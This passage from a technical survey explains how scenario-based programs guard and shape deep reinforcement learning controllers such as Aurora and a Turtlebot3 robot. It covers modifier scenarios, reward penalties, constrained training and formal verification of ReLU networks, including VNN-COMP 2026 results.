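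A distance guard can also fail to prevent a collision even when its logic is correct. The condition *P* depends on the sensor reading, which may differ from the true distance. With a threshold of 0.22, the guard does nothing if the sensor returns 0.23 when the obstacle is at 0.21. The threshold also has to allow for how far the robot travels before its next decision. If the robot can travel 0.25 in that time, the same guard will sometimes act too late.

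### Modifier scenarios

The Aurora case shows a limitation of the original construction. Suppose a rule for the scavenger mode halves the network's chosen rate when there is competing traffic. A scenario can apply this rule only if it has access to the network's choice. In ordinary scenario-based programming, however, a scenario receives the choice only when the event occurs, and by then the controller has already changed the rate.

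Ashrov and Katz could work around the timing with a proxy event, which stands in for the real one. The network's scenario requests an event such as ProposeRate(16). Only an override scenario waits for this event. It then halves the number and requests SetRate(8), which changes the sending rate.

Proxy events make the program clumsier. Each output needs two events, and each decision takes an additional round. Scenarios that responded to the network's original output may have to be changed to respond to the new event, which undermines the idea that engineers can add a rule without changing existing ones. If the program allows a new sensor reading between the two rounds, the action may be based on outdated readings. The engineer can block sensor events during the gap, but this adds another rule just to support the workaround.

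Ashrov and Katz therefore proposed modifier scenarios, which can react to the network's choice in the same time step. In the notation of the earlier definition, a modifier scenario can be written as

$$O^M = \langle Q^M, \delta^M, q_0^M, f^M \rangle$$

*Q*ᴹ is the modifier's set of states, and has nothing to do with the output condition *Q* in an override rule. As in an ordinary scenario, *q*₀ᴹ is the initial state and δᴹ gives the next state after each event. A function *f*ᴹ takes the place of the maps for requested and blocked events. It looks at what the other scenarios have declared in the current round and determines the event that occurs:

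$$e = f^M\left(q^M,\ \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} R_i(q_i),\ \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B_i(q_i)\right)$$

All the scenarios, including the modifier, then move to their next states according to *e*. In the rate example, the network's scenario requests SetRate(16). The modifier finds this request and returns SetRate(8), so the program never carries out the original choice.

Ashrov and Katz replace the override rule's fixed action α with a function *f*, so a rule becomes ⟨*P*, *Q*, *f*⟩. When *P* and *Q* both hold, the controller applies *f* to the network's output and uses the result. For the scavenger mode, *P* could be "there is competing traffic", *Q* could be "the proposed rate is above the minimum", and *f*(*r*) could be *r*/2. The old form is the special case in which *f* always returns α.

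A guard that only blocks events preserves the program's safety properties about the order of events, but a modifier may not. In the example, the modifier produces SetRate(8), which no other scenario requested, so engineers would have to check the old safety properties again. The form of *f*ᴹ also allows it to return an event that a guard has blocked. Designers who want blocks to be final have to require that *e* lies outside the blocked set.

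Unlike guards, modifiers can give different results depending on the order in which they are applied. Suppose one modifier halves the rate and another subtracts 2. Starting from 16, the result is 6 if the halving comes first and 7 if the subtraction comes first. A program with several modifiers therefore needs a rule for their order, and Katz criticized hand-written overrides partly because they raise this question of precedence.

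### Are scenarios better than ordinary override code?

The corner example illustrates Katz's objection to corrections in ordinary Python. Suppose an engineer writes the two rules as if-statements that run after the network. One changes FORWARD to LEFT when *d* ≤ 0.2, and the other changes LEFT to FORWARD when *l* ≤ 0.2. If the network outputs FORWARD and the statements run in that order, the first changes the action to LEFT, the second changes it back, and the robot drives at the obstacle. In the opposite order, the robot turns into the wall. The program reports no error in either case. The scenario version also fails, because it deadlocks, but a model checker can find the deadlock before the robot moves.

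But that comparison uses rather poor Python. A more careful programmer could write a list of rules that each return a set of forbidden actions, combine the sets, and take the highest-scoring action outside them. Reinforcement learning engineers call this action masking, and it takes only a few lines. It gives the same result as the formula for *a*(*x*), it doesn't depend on the order of the rules, and the program can report an error when no action is left. Scenarios add little to this for rules that depend only on the current readings.

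Scenarios are more useful when a rule concerns a sequence of events. The Custard guard has to count the actions the controller took, which may differ from those the network proposed if another rule intervened. A scenario counts the right actions by default because it waits for events that occurred. In ordinary code, a counter that runs before the other overrides would count the proposals. Existing tools can also model-check and repair scenarios, while an engineer would first have to describe a hand-written mask in a form that a checker can read. The same language can express the rest of the system, so the guards need not be a separate layer.

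None of these studies measures the advantage directly. Katz says in the 2021 chapter that writing override rules as scenarios can make them easier for humans to understand. To test that, researchers would have to give programmers the same rules as scenarios and as ordinary code, and record how quickly and accurately they find conflicts or make changes. The timings in *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compare scenario tools and techniques with one another, so they do not show how a scenario program's running time compares with a simple mask's. On the evidence so far, scenarios are a workable way to write override rules and probably a good one for rules with memory. The claim that they are better than well-organised ordinary code still rests on reasoning about their design.

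### Could enough rules replace the network?

Katz's reply, that the rules mostly forbid actions and leave the network to choose among the rest, holds up well for guards.

If all pairs of readings are equally likely, the invented robot's two guards leave both FORWARD and LEFT available on 64% of inputs, one of the two on 32%, and only STOP on 4%. The network's ranking decides how the robot moves in the 64%. Raising both thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut that share to 25%, but it would also leave STOP as the only option on another 25%, making the robot much less useful. Adding prohibitions tends to stop a robot from moving at all well before it enables the robot to navigate without a network.

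The reply is weaker for rules that specify what to do. A guard that blocks everything except α fixes the output, and a modifier can compute an output that the network never ranked. When Aurora gives way to other traffic, the scenarios are supplying part of the control strategy. An engineer could write enough rules of this kind to cover most of a task, and for a simple task that might be the better solution. For difficult tasks, nobody knows how to write down the whole strategy. BPpy's developers intend scenarios to specify the behaviour only partially, with a learned component filling in the rest.

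Frequent overrides are also a sign that the network may need retraining. Each override takes the vehicle somewhere the network would not have taken it, and after enough of them the network may be making decisions from positions it rarely met in training. Engineers could log which guards intervene, and how often, to decide when to retrain the network with the rules in place.

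## How can scenarios shape a network during training?

Scenarios can also change the network itself, which run-time guards do not do. Engineers run the scenario program alongside the learner and adjust the training signal whenever the learner takes an action that a scenario blocks. Yerushalmi and colleagues lower the reward, while Corsi and colleagues count violations as separate costs and leave the reward unchanged.

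### Turning a block into a penalty

Yerushalmi and colleagues match each of the network's possible actions with one event in the scenario program. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The agent selects an action.
2. The simulated surroundings move to a new state and return a candidate reward, R̃.
3. The scenario program receives the matching event and checks whether any scenario is blocking it.
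4. The agent receives the candidate reward if the action was allowed, and a reduced one if it was blocked.

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \alpha \tilde{R}_t - \Delta & \text{if a scenario blocks the action} \\ \tilde{R}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here α is a scaling factor between −1 and 1, and Δ is a fixed deduction. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus Δ when α is 1, and only −Δ when α is 0.

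Blocking an event therefore only penalizes the agent during training, whereas in an ordinary scenario program it prevents the event. The agent has already acted in the simulator, so the scenarios move to their next states as if the event were allowed. If two rules together forbid every action, the program continues, and the agent has to break one of them and take the penalty.

The scenarios may also have events of their own. After each of the agent's actions, the execution mechanism runs these events until none is enabled, then waits for the agent's next action. In the water tank, for example, engineers could train an agent to keep the temperature steady and run only the Stability scenario alongside it. The agent would decide when to add water and would lose reward for adding hot or cold water twice in a row.

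In this version, the scenarios receive the agent's actions but no information about its surroundings, so a rule can limit repeated turns but can't depend on the distance to an obstacle. Yerushalmi and colleagues left adding that information for later work. To implement the method, they connected BPpy to AI-Gym, a Python library of training environments, and changed the function that returns each step's reward, so they didn't have to change the learning algorithm.

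### The Aurora experiment

Yerushalmi and colleagues tested the method on the congestion controller Aurora. Aurora's developers had asked whether they could train it to share a connection fairly with other traffic. A controller that keeps raising its sending rate can crowd out other traffic, so Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote a scenario against three increases in a row. The scenario counts consecutive increases and resets the count whenever Aurora lowers or holds the rate.

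The researchers set α to 0 and gave the agent a reward of −4.5 for each violation. The paper requires Δ to be zero or more but prints it as −4.5, which would reward the agent for breaking the rule. The researchers chose the size of the penalty by trial. With a penalty of 2 or less, the agent failed to follow the rule, and a penalty of 10 or more disrupted its learning of the main task.

Setting α to 0 can also increase the reward for breaking the rule, because the penalty replaces the ordinary reward. In a step that would have earned −6, breaking the rule raises the reward to −4.5. This happens only if ordinary rewards can fall below −4.5, and a designer can avoid it by setting α to 1.

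The ordinary agent broke the rule 35 to 45 times in each training episode of 400 steps, or 9–11% of the time. The agent trained with the scenario broke it once or twice per episode, or about 0.34% of the time. Both reached similar rewards, but the agent with the scenario took about 40,000 epochs to do so, while the ordinary one took about 3,000.

A roughly thirtyfold drop is unlikely to be noise, but the experiment compares only one agent of each kind on one rule, and the counts come from the training runs, not a separate test. It also measures obedience to the rule, not fairness to other senders. Aurora could keep raising its rate twice and then holding it once without ever breaking the rule. To find out whether other senders benefit, researchers would have to measure their throughput.

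The printed code also has a counting error. It starts blocking after three increases, so the first penalty falls on the fourth, although the text describes a penalty on the third. An agent trained with that code would have little reason to avoid exactly three increases in a row, so the results suggest that the experiment used a correct version.

In the journal version, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2023) present the method as a way to make an agent respect several constraints. Their case study is again congestion control.

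### Counting violations separately

With a penalty, someone has to find the number that works. In the Aurora study 2 was too small and 10 too large, and nothing about the rule itself pointed to 4.5. Corsi and colleagues ask the designer for a more natural quantity, the number of violations to tolerate in an episode.

Each scenario *k* has a cost of 1 when it blocks the agent's action and 0 otherwise. The sum of these costs over an episode is the number of times the agent broke rule *k*. Training aims to maximize the expected return *J_R* while keeping *J_k*, the expected number of violations of rule *k*, at or below a limit *d_k* for every *k*.

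Corsi and colleagues start from a standard technique that turns this into a problem without hard limits, using a Lagrange multiplier λ for each rule:

$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\theta) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left( J_k(\theta) - d_k \right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Corsi and colleagues print the maximum and minimum the other way round, but their update rules follow the order shown here. Each multiplier sets the penalty per violation. If the limit is one violation per episode and the agent commits 13, the penalty rises, and it falls when the agent stays below the limit. Training adjusts the weights and the penalties together, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

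In practice, the plain technique is unstable. Early in training, the agent often breaks the rules and has not yet learned its task. The penalties rise sharply, and the agent learns little except how to avoid violations. For example, a robot can obey a rule against turning back and forth by never turning.

Corsi and colleagues made several changes to prevent this. They gave the reward its own weight, *w*, and rescaled the raw multipliers λ̃ so that all the weights add up to 1 and the rules together never outweigh the reward:

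$$\lambda_k = \frac{\tilde{\lambda}_k}{2\sum_j \tilde{\lambda}_j}, \qquad w = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

For example, raw multipliers of 6, 2 and 2 become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for the reward. The multipliers start at zero and stay there until the agent has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. After that, they change at a tenth of the speed of the network's weights. The agent therefore learns to do the job before it learns to do it within the rules.

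The rescaling caps the penalty at one unit of reward per violation, so an agent that gains more than that by breaking a rule will keep breaking it. In the plain technique, the penalty can keep rising until the agent complies.

### Three rules for a Turtlebot3

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on the Turtlebot3's navigation task. The network had nine inputs: seven distances from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the target. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions, FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and -1 for a collision. At every other step, it was three times the decrease in the robot's distance to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage delay.

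Ordinary training could produce agents that reached the target about 95% of the time, but even these agents behaved oddly. They turned left and right on the spot, turned the long way round, or turned away from a target that was straight ahead with nothing in the way. Corsi and colleagues wrote a scenario against each of these behaviors. The last scenario needs sensor readings, which events could carry in their method but not in the earlier one.

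| Rule | What it blocks | Violations per episode with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid back-and-forth rotation | After a turn, the opposite turn, until the robot moves forward | About 13 |
| Avoid turns larger than 180° | More turns in the same direction after a long run of them | About 3 |
| Avoid turning when clear | Both turns, when the target is straight ahead and the way is clear | About 17 |

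They trained agents from more than 100 random starting points, or seeds, for each algorithm. With all three rules, violations of each fell almost to zero, and the average success rate settled at about 95%, compared with 87% for ordinary training. The back-and-forth rule alone improved success by the same amount. They then ran trained networks on a physical robot and found that it behaved much like the simulated one, though they give no figures.

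This is considerably stronger evidence than the Aurora study, because an average difference over 100 seeds does not depend on one lucky run. The rise in success also makes sense, since a robot that dithers on the spot wastes steps, and forbidding this pushes it towards a better policy. However, all three rules happen to help with the task. A rule that slowed the robot or sent it on a detour, as many safety rules do, would be a harder test.

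The violation counts depend on details of the code. After a left turn, the back-and-forth scenario blocks right turns, although it is described in the caption beside the code as blocking left turns. If the agent turns right anyway, the scenario also blocks left turns and keeps both blocks until the robot moves forward. Every further turn on the spot then counts as another violation, so some of the baseline's 13 violations may be ordinary turns that followed a single reversal. The rule on large turns has a counting error like Aurora's. Each turn rotates the robot by 30°, so the seventh in a row takes it past 180°, but the printed code first penalises the ninth.

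The network also cannot directly detect when two of these rules apply, because its nine inputs describe the present and do not include its last action. It can follow the back-and-forth rule only if it never outputs a right turn for the readings that come after a left turn. The results show that training can mostly achieve this. Adding the previous action or the current state of the scenarios to the inputs would probably make the rules easier to learn.

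### Comparisons with other training methods

Corsi and colleagues compared their method with the fixed penalties of Yerushalmi and colleagues. With all three rules and a penalty of 1.0, the fixed-penalty agents succeeded less often. With a penalty of 0.05, they broke the back-and-forth rule more often.

The sizes of the penalties help explain both results. With a penalty of 1.0, one unnecessary turn is penalized as heavily as a crash. An agent that starts with the baseline's 33 or so violations per episode would lose about 33 in penalties, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the target. With a penalty of 0.05, the 13 back-and-forth violations would add up to 0.65, so reaching the target would still be worthwhile even for an agent that ignores the rule.

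The comparison shows that a badly chosen penalty does poorly on one measure or the other, which agrees with the findings of Yerushalmi and colleagues. But the two graphs use different penalties, so they don't show that every fixed penalty would do worse than the constrained method. A value between 0.05 and 1.0 might do well on both measures. The better argument for the constrained method is that engineers don't have to search for that value, although they still have to choose the limits and the settings that keep training stable.

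Corsi and colleagues also ran the Lagrangian technique without their changes. It reduced violations but didn't reach a high success rate, so the changes matter. The team also presents the approach in a peer-reviewed conference paper, *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*.

### Why violations become rare but do not disappear

Even a perfectly trained agent may break a rule, because the best policy is to take a forbidden action whenever it gains more future reward than the penalty takes away. Raising the penalty makes such cases rarer, but the Aurora study shows that a high penalty soon starts to hurt performance on the task.

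In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) explains that the numerical methods used in training only approximate the best policy, so he considers it practically impossible to obtain a network with no violations this way. Training also adjusts the weights in response to the situations the agent meets, so it does not correct the network's behaviour in situations that never came up.

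A limit on rule violations does not solve this, because it applies to an average. Suppose the limit is one violation per 100 episodes, and a certain narrow doorway comes up once per 100 episodes. An agent that breaks the rule every time it reaches the doorway stays within the limit. This is a serious weakness for safety rules, because dangerous situations are often rare.

Corsi accepts this and divides requirements into soft and hard ones. In his example, a racing car should normally follow the ideal line but leave it to overtake or when the track is wet, so following the line is a soft requirement. Avoiding obstacles is a hard requirement because driving into one is never acceptable. He uses training for the soft requirements and checks the hard ones by formal verification before deployment. That check is necessary because verification found possible violations in some of the Turtlebot3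 networks trained with the rules.

Whether a low violation rate is good enough depends on the vehicle and the rule. A controller that made ten decisions a second and broke a rule in 0.34% of them would break it about once every 30 seconds. That may be fine for a rule about smooth driving, but not for one about pedestrians.

The agent also has to break the rules to learn them, because the penalty and the cost have no effect until it does. If the vehicle could hurt someone, this part of the training has to happen in a simulator.

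### Adding more rules

Fixed penalties become harder to set as rules accumulate. Yerushalmi and colleagues use one α and one Δ for the whole scenario program, so an action that breaks two rules gets no larger penalty than an action that breaks one, and breaking a trivial rule is penalized as much as breaking a vital one. They planned to let scenarios distinguish slightly undesirable actions from extremely undesirable ones.

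Giving every rule its own penalty means setting several numbers that affect one another. Suppose an engineer has tuned a penalty for turning back and forth and now adds one for turning when the way is clear. Some turns break both rules and are penalised twice, which may discourage the agent from turning even where it should. The engineer then has to lower the original penalty and check that the agent still obeys that rule. Corsi and colleagues argue that such readjustment could become very difficult with many scenarios. Corsi's thesis also cites work by Roy and colleagues in which advanced algorithms struggled once the reward contained more than three behavioural requirements.

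Each rule has its own penalty, which adjusts automatically, but the penalties aren't independent. The rules share at most half of the total weight, so each new rule that the agent breaks takes weight from the others. The penalty for a violation can reach one unit of reward with one active rule, but only a third of a unit with three equally weighted rules and a tenth with ten. Corsi and colleagues tested one to three rules and left larger numbers for later work.

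Rules can also conflict. If the Turtlebot3 has turned left many times in a row, the rule on large turns blocks LEFT and the back-and-forth rule blocks RIGHT, leaving only FORWARD. If there is a wall ahead, these two scenarios would drive the robot into it when used as run-time guards. In training, the robot can break a rule and turn, which brings a smaller penalty than a collision. This is one advantage of treating rules as penalties, and a good reason to check training rules again before using them as guards.

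More recent work suggests that penalties need something to balance them. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for rule violations that a program can check, and finds that an agent trained on penalties alone learns to do nothing. It recommends keeping task success as the main learning signal, pairing each penalty with a reward for meeting the requirement, and including a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour in training. Without the matching reward, agents learned compliance more slowly and less steadily. The delayed start used by Corsi and colleagues also keeps task success as the main signal early in training. Yerushalmi and colleagues had listed rewards for desirable actions as future work.

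### Learning the rule from labelled mistakes

The approaches above assume that engineers can write down what the agent should not do. Carmel and Katz (2023) avoid this assumption in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They run a trained agent, label its choices as desirable or undesirable, and fit a decision tree to the labels. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple tests, so people can read and correct it. They then retrain the agent, changing the reward whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable.

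The penalty multiplies a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 and divides a negative reward by it. With a factor of 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. The penalty therefore never improves a reward, even a very bad one, but it has no effect when the reward is zero.

| System | Labelled mistake | Reduction in mistakes | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
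| Aurora | Lowering the rate on an almost perfect network | About 60% | Same or higher | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights at a junction | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | About 89% | Higher | About 11% per episode |
| The game Snake | Turning away from the apple with nothing in the way | About 93% | About 1.5% lower | About 1% |

As in the scenario studies, the method greatly reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them, and harsh penalties caused some loss of performance. The experiments do not really test the case that motivates the method, in which an expert recognises bad behaviour but can't define it. Carmel and Katz labelled Aurora's mistakes with a simple formula based on low latency and a threshold of 1.2 on the ratio of packets sent to packets received. The tree then recovered thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, which confirms that it can recover a known rule from examples.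 An expert who can't define the behaviour would probably label it less consistently, making it harder for the tree to learn a rule.

### Letting the network choose among permitted events

The roles can also be reversed, so that the scenarios make up the main program and the network only decides which permitted event happens next. Eitan and Harel combined reinforcement learning with live sequence charts in this way in 2011. In the robot football game of Elyasaf and colleagues (2019), this approach made the player better at grabbing the ball.

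*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses an algorithm called Maskable PPO for this. The network gives every event *e* a score *z_e*, but only the enabled events *E*(*q*) can receive any probability:

$$\pi(e \mid q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{e' \in E(q)} \exp(z_{e'})} & \text{if } e \in E(q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore never selects a blocked event during or after training. The network's inputs are the scenarios' variables, which indicate which rules currently apply. The Turtlebot3's network lacked this information.

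Programmers also write the reward into the scenarios. In the pancake program, the scenario that requests blueberries gives a reward of −0.0001 at each step while it waits and 1 once the blueberries are added. Yaacov and colleagues derive the reward automatically from the must-finish marks. In both cases, the network learns to bring about the desired events, while the scenarios guarantee that forbidden ones don't happen.

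The same study tests a harder decision problem, a game in which an opponent randomly flips rows and columns of a grid of bits and the agent tries to switch on as many bits as possible. The scenarios describe the legal moves, and the agent learns a strategy, so nobody has to write one. The learned strategy did better on 4×4, 5×5 and 6×6 grids than always taking the move with the largest immediate gain, and equally well on a 3×3 grid.

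This arrangement could also help where a run-time guard would force a network into a poor second choice. If engineers trained a vehicle's network with the guards in place, the network would learn to rank the actions the guards allow. The guards would have to stay in the finished system, because a network that could never take a forbidden action during training would not have learned to avoid it.

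However, Corsi cites studies in which hard restrictions during training led to worse policies, or to agents so cautious that they stopped acting. For this reason, his own method lets the agent explore freely. The studies he cites used other tasks and other kinds of restriction. Neither the Turtlebot3 nor the BPpy experiments compare penalties, separate costs and blocked actions on the same agent, so it is unclear which would produce the best agent for a given set of rules.

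## How is a trained network verified against a scenario?

A verification query has three parts: a trained network *N*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* on its outputs. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies both conditions:

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \land Q(N(x))$$

*Q* describes the behaviour the engineer does not want. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, a small network's output should stay below 40 whenever its two inputs are non-negative. *P* is the condition that the inputs are non-negative, and *Q* is the condition that the output is at least 40. Inputs of 2 and 3 produce 48, so the verifier returns SAT with those inputs as a counterexample. UNSAT would mean that no such input exists and the property always holds.

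An override rule ⟨*P*, *Q*, α⟩ tests the same two conditions at run time, so the query checks whether the rule could ever take effect. For a guard scenario without memory, *P* is the set of readings for which the scenario blocks an action, and *Q* is the condition that the network gives that action the highest score. An UNSAT answer means the guard is redundant for that network.

### A query for the two-distance robot

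The invented robot from the discussion of guards scores FORWARD at ReLU(2*d* − *l*) and LEFT at ReLU(*l* − *d*) + 0.1, where *d* is the distance ahead and *l* the clearance on the left. An engineer wants to know whether FORWARD can win when an obstacle is within 0.2:

$$P:\; 0 \le d \le 0.2,\; 0 \le l \le 1 \qquad Q:\; \text{ReLU}(2d - l) > \text{ReLU}(l - d) + 0.1$$

Without the ReLUs, the query would be a set of linear inequalities, which standard linear programming methods solve quickly even with thousands of variables. A ReLU bends at zero but is linear on each side. It is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A solver can therefore split the query into cases that fix each ReLU as active or inactive, and solve a linear problem for each case.

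| 2*d* − *l* | *l* − *d* | FORWARD wins if | Possible with *d* ≤ 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 2*d* − *l* > 0.1 | Yes, at *d* = 0.2, *l* = 0 |
| Active | Active | 2*d* − *l* > *l* − *d* + 0.1 | Yes, at *d* = 0.2, *l* = 0.22 |
| Inactive | Active | 0 > *l* − *d* + 0.1 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 > 0.1 | No |

The solver can stop at the first solution. The query is SAT because FORWARD scores highest, 0.4 to 0.1, at *d* = 0.2 and *l* = 0, the corner where the unguarded robot drives at the obstacle.

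Suppose the engineer adds *l* ≥ 0.4 to *P*. The solver can now answer the query without splitting any cases. Since 2*d* is at most 0.4, 2*d* − *l* cannot exceed zero, so FORWARD always scores 0. Since *l* − *d* is at least 0.2, LEFT scores at least 0.3, so the query is UNSAT. Working out the range of each neuron in this way is called bound tightening. It saves a lot of work because each ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero halves the number of cases.

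The engineer can then search for the point where the verifier's answer changes. Amir and colleagues used binary search to do this for the congestion controller Aurora, calling the verifier on the midpoint of a range and moving one end according to the answer. For the robot, requiring *l* ≥ 0.2 gives SAT and *l* ≥ 0.3 gives UNSAT, and further queries narrow the boundary to 0.25. At that point both actions score 0.15, so the engineer would also check how the controller breaks ties. A guard on FORWARD is needed only for left clearances up to 0.25, which a single counterexample could not have shown.

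### Why larger networks are hard to check

A network with *k* ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases. The Turtlebot3's navigation network has 64 hidden neurons, so it has up to about 18 billion billion cases. Bound tightening removes most of these in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

The problem is NP-complete. It is in the class NP because a proposed solution, given as a list of which ReLUs are active, can be checked quickly with one linear program. It is as hard as any problem in NP because logic puzzles can be rewritten as ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this with random 3-SAT formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause.

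One neuron can represent that clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could still take values such as 0.5, so a second output must rule these out. For an input *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) − 2ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is zero only at 0 and 1. A query that requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0 is then SAT exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

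This describes the worst case. Trained controllers don't usually encode logic puzzles, and many queries about them finish quickly. But the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how long a particular query will take.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

A verifier is sound if it never returns UNSAT when a violating input exists, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time and memory. A tool that only computes bounds can be sound but incomplete, because its bounds may be too loose to show whether a violating input exists, in which case it returns "unknown".

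In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first sound and complete solvers for ReLU networks. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, tries to repair the violation, and splits only the neurons where repair keeps failing. Corsi and colleagues used Marabou, the 2019 successor to Reluplex, on their robot networks.

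The strongest current tools rely less on exact linear programming. They enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines and push these lines through the whole network. If a neuron's input *z* lies between *L* and *U*, with *L* below zero and *U* above it, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{U(z - L)}{U - L}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The tool adjusts α to tighten the result. If the output bounds rule out *Q*, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise, the tool splits a neuron or an input range and tries again on each part. This is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can work on many parts at once. NeuralSAT, which is closer to Reluplex's logic-solving approach, also records combinations of ReLU states that led to contradictions so that it doesn't explore them again.

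The competition tests such tools on common hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the regular track, which contained 3,373 queries. Marabou did not take part. These were the four highest-placed tools in that track:

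| Tool | Queries solved | Incorrect answers, or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team that had won four times in a row by October 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). The runner-up is more surprising because its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds without splitting. It still solved 1,551 queries (46%), which suggests that many of the competition's queries are no longer difficult.

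As the last column of the table shows, a verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers, because programs have bugs. The organisers can usually catch a wrong UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the true number of errors could be higher. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, so rounding may make an input very close to the boundary count as a violation in one and not in the other. Ladner and colleagues describe proof certificates for UNSAT answers, which a separate program could check, as a longer-term goal for the competition.

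Success in verifying the larger competition networks, some with over 100 million parameters, is also weaker evidence that controllers can be verified than the sizes suggest. Most of these benchmarks cover small disturbances around one image or part of the input range. A query about a robot may cover nearly every combination of readings it could receive, which means far fewer neurons stay on one side of zero.

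### Turning a rule with memory into a query

Some scenarios block an action because of what happened earlier. For example, the rule against back-and-forth rotation blocks a right turn after a left one. Checking whether a controller breaks such a rule takes more than a single pass through the network, so the query includes several copies of the network, one for each time step. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to learned controllers in computer and networked systems, and later studies adapted it to robots.

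Suppose *a*₀, …, *a*ₖ₋₁ is a sequence of actions whose last member the scenario blocks. The query is

$$\exists x_0, \dots, x_{k-1}:\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[N(x_t) \text{ scores } a_t \text{ highest}\big] \;\land\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{k-2} T(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$$

The copies of the network share the same weights. The relation *T* links each set of readings to the next. Without it, the verifier could pair a left turn in one room with a right turn in another. The query doesn't include the scenario's memory, because the engineer has already used it to work out which sequences are forbidden.

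Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, found a simple form of *T* for turning on the spot. The robot's seven laser readings are 30° apart, and each turn is also 30°, so a turn slides the readings along by one place. If *r*₁ is the reading furthest to the right and *r*₇ the one furthest to the left, a left turn gives

$$r_i^{(t+1)} = r_{i+1}^{(t)} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 6$$

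The new *r*₇ covers a direction the robot has not yet measured, so the verifier may choose any value for it. The direction of the target changes by 30° and its distance stays the same. These constraints are all linear, as the solvers require.

The back-and-forth rule requires only two copies, because any run that turns one way and later the other, without moving forward in between, must contain two consecutive opposite turns. One query asserts LEFT and then RIGHT, and another asserts the reverse.

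A SAT answer to the two-step query means that the robot can enter an infinite loop, which violates the liveness requirement that it eventually reaches its target. After a left turn and a right turn, the robot faces the way it started. If nothing around it has moved, its readings are the same as before, so a network that always takes its highest-scoring action will repeat the two turns forever.

For the rule against turns larger than 180°, seven left turns in a row make 210°, so the query needs seven copies of the network, with LEFT selected in each. Together the copies have 448 ReLUs and 63 inputs. The links reduce the inputs to 14 independent values: one distance for each of 12 directions around the robot, plus the target's distance and direction. By the seventh copy, the newest reading points in the same direction as the first copy's *r*₁, and the encoding should make the two equal. If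 the engineer omits this constraint, an UNSAT answer is still valid, because the verifier has searched every possible case along with some impossible ones, but a SAT answer may describe a room that cannot exist.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues use 12 copies, for a full circle. Twelve turns bring the robot back to its original heading and readings, so a SAT answer again shows an infinite loop. This requirement is weaker than the scenario, because a robot that turns left eight times and then drives off breaks the rule on large turns without completing the circle.

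Each query covers only a few steps but may begin with any readings, so UNSAT rules out the forbidden sequence at every point in a run. Amir, Schapira and Katz's bounded checks of Aurora instead begin in a given initial state, so finding no violation within *k* steps does not rule out a later one. Proving such properties for unlimited time takes additional techniques.

The method depends on turns being easy to predict. When a robot moves forward, its next readings depend on the shape of the walls, so no fixed linear formula describes the change. Corsi notes in his thesis that multi-step verifiers of this kind can handle only linear relations between steps. He suggests replacing the exact relation with a looser linear one that covers every real outcome. UNSAT answers would remain valid, but the verifier would return more counterexamples that could never happen.

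Tools may soon make these queries easier to write. Earlier versions of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, so engineers had to build the copies into one large network themselves. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express such properties, and the entrants handled most benchmarks written in it.

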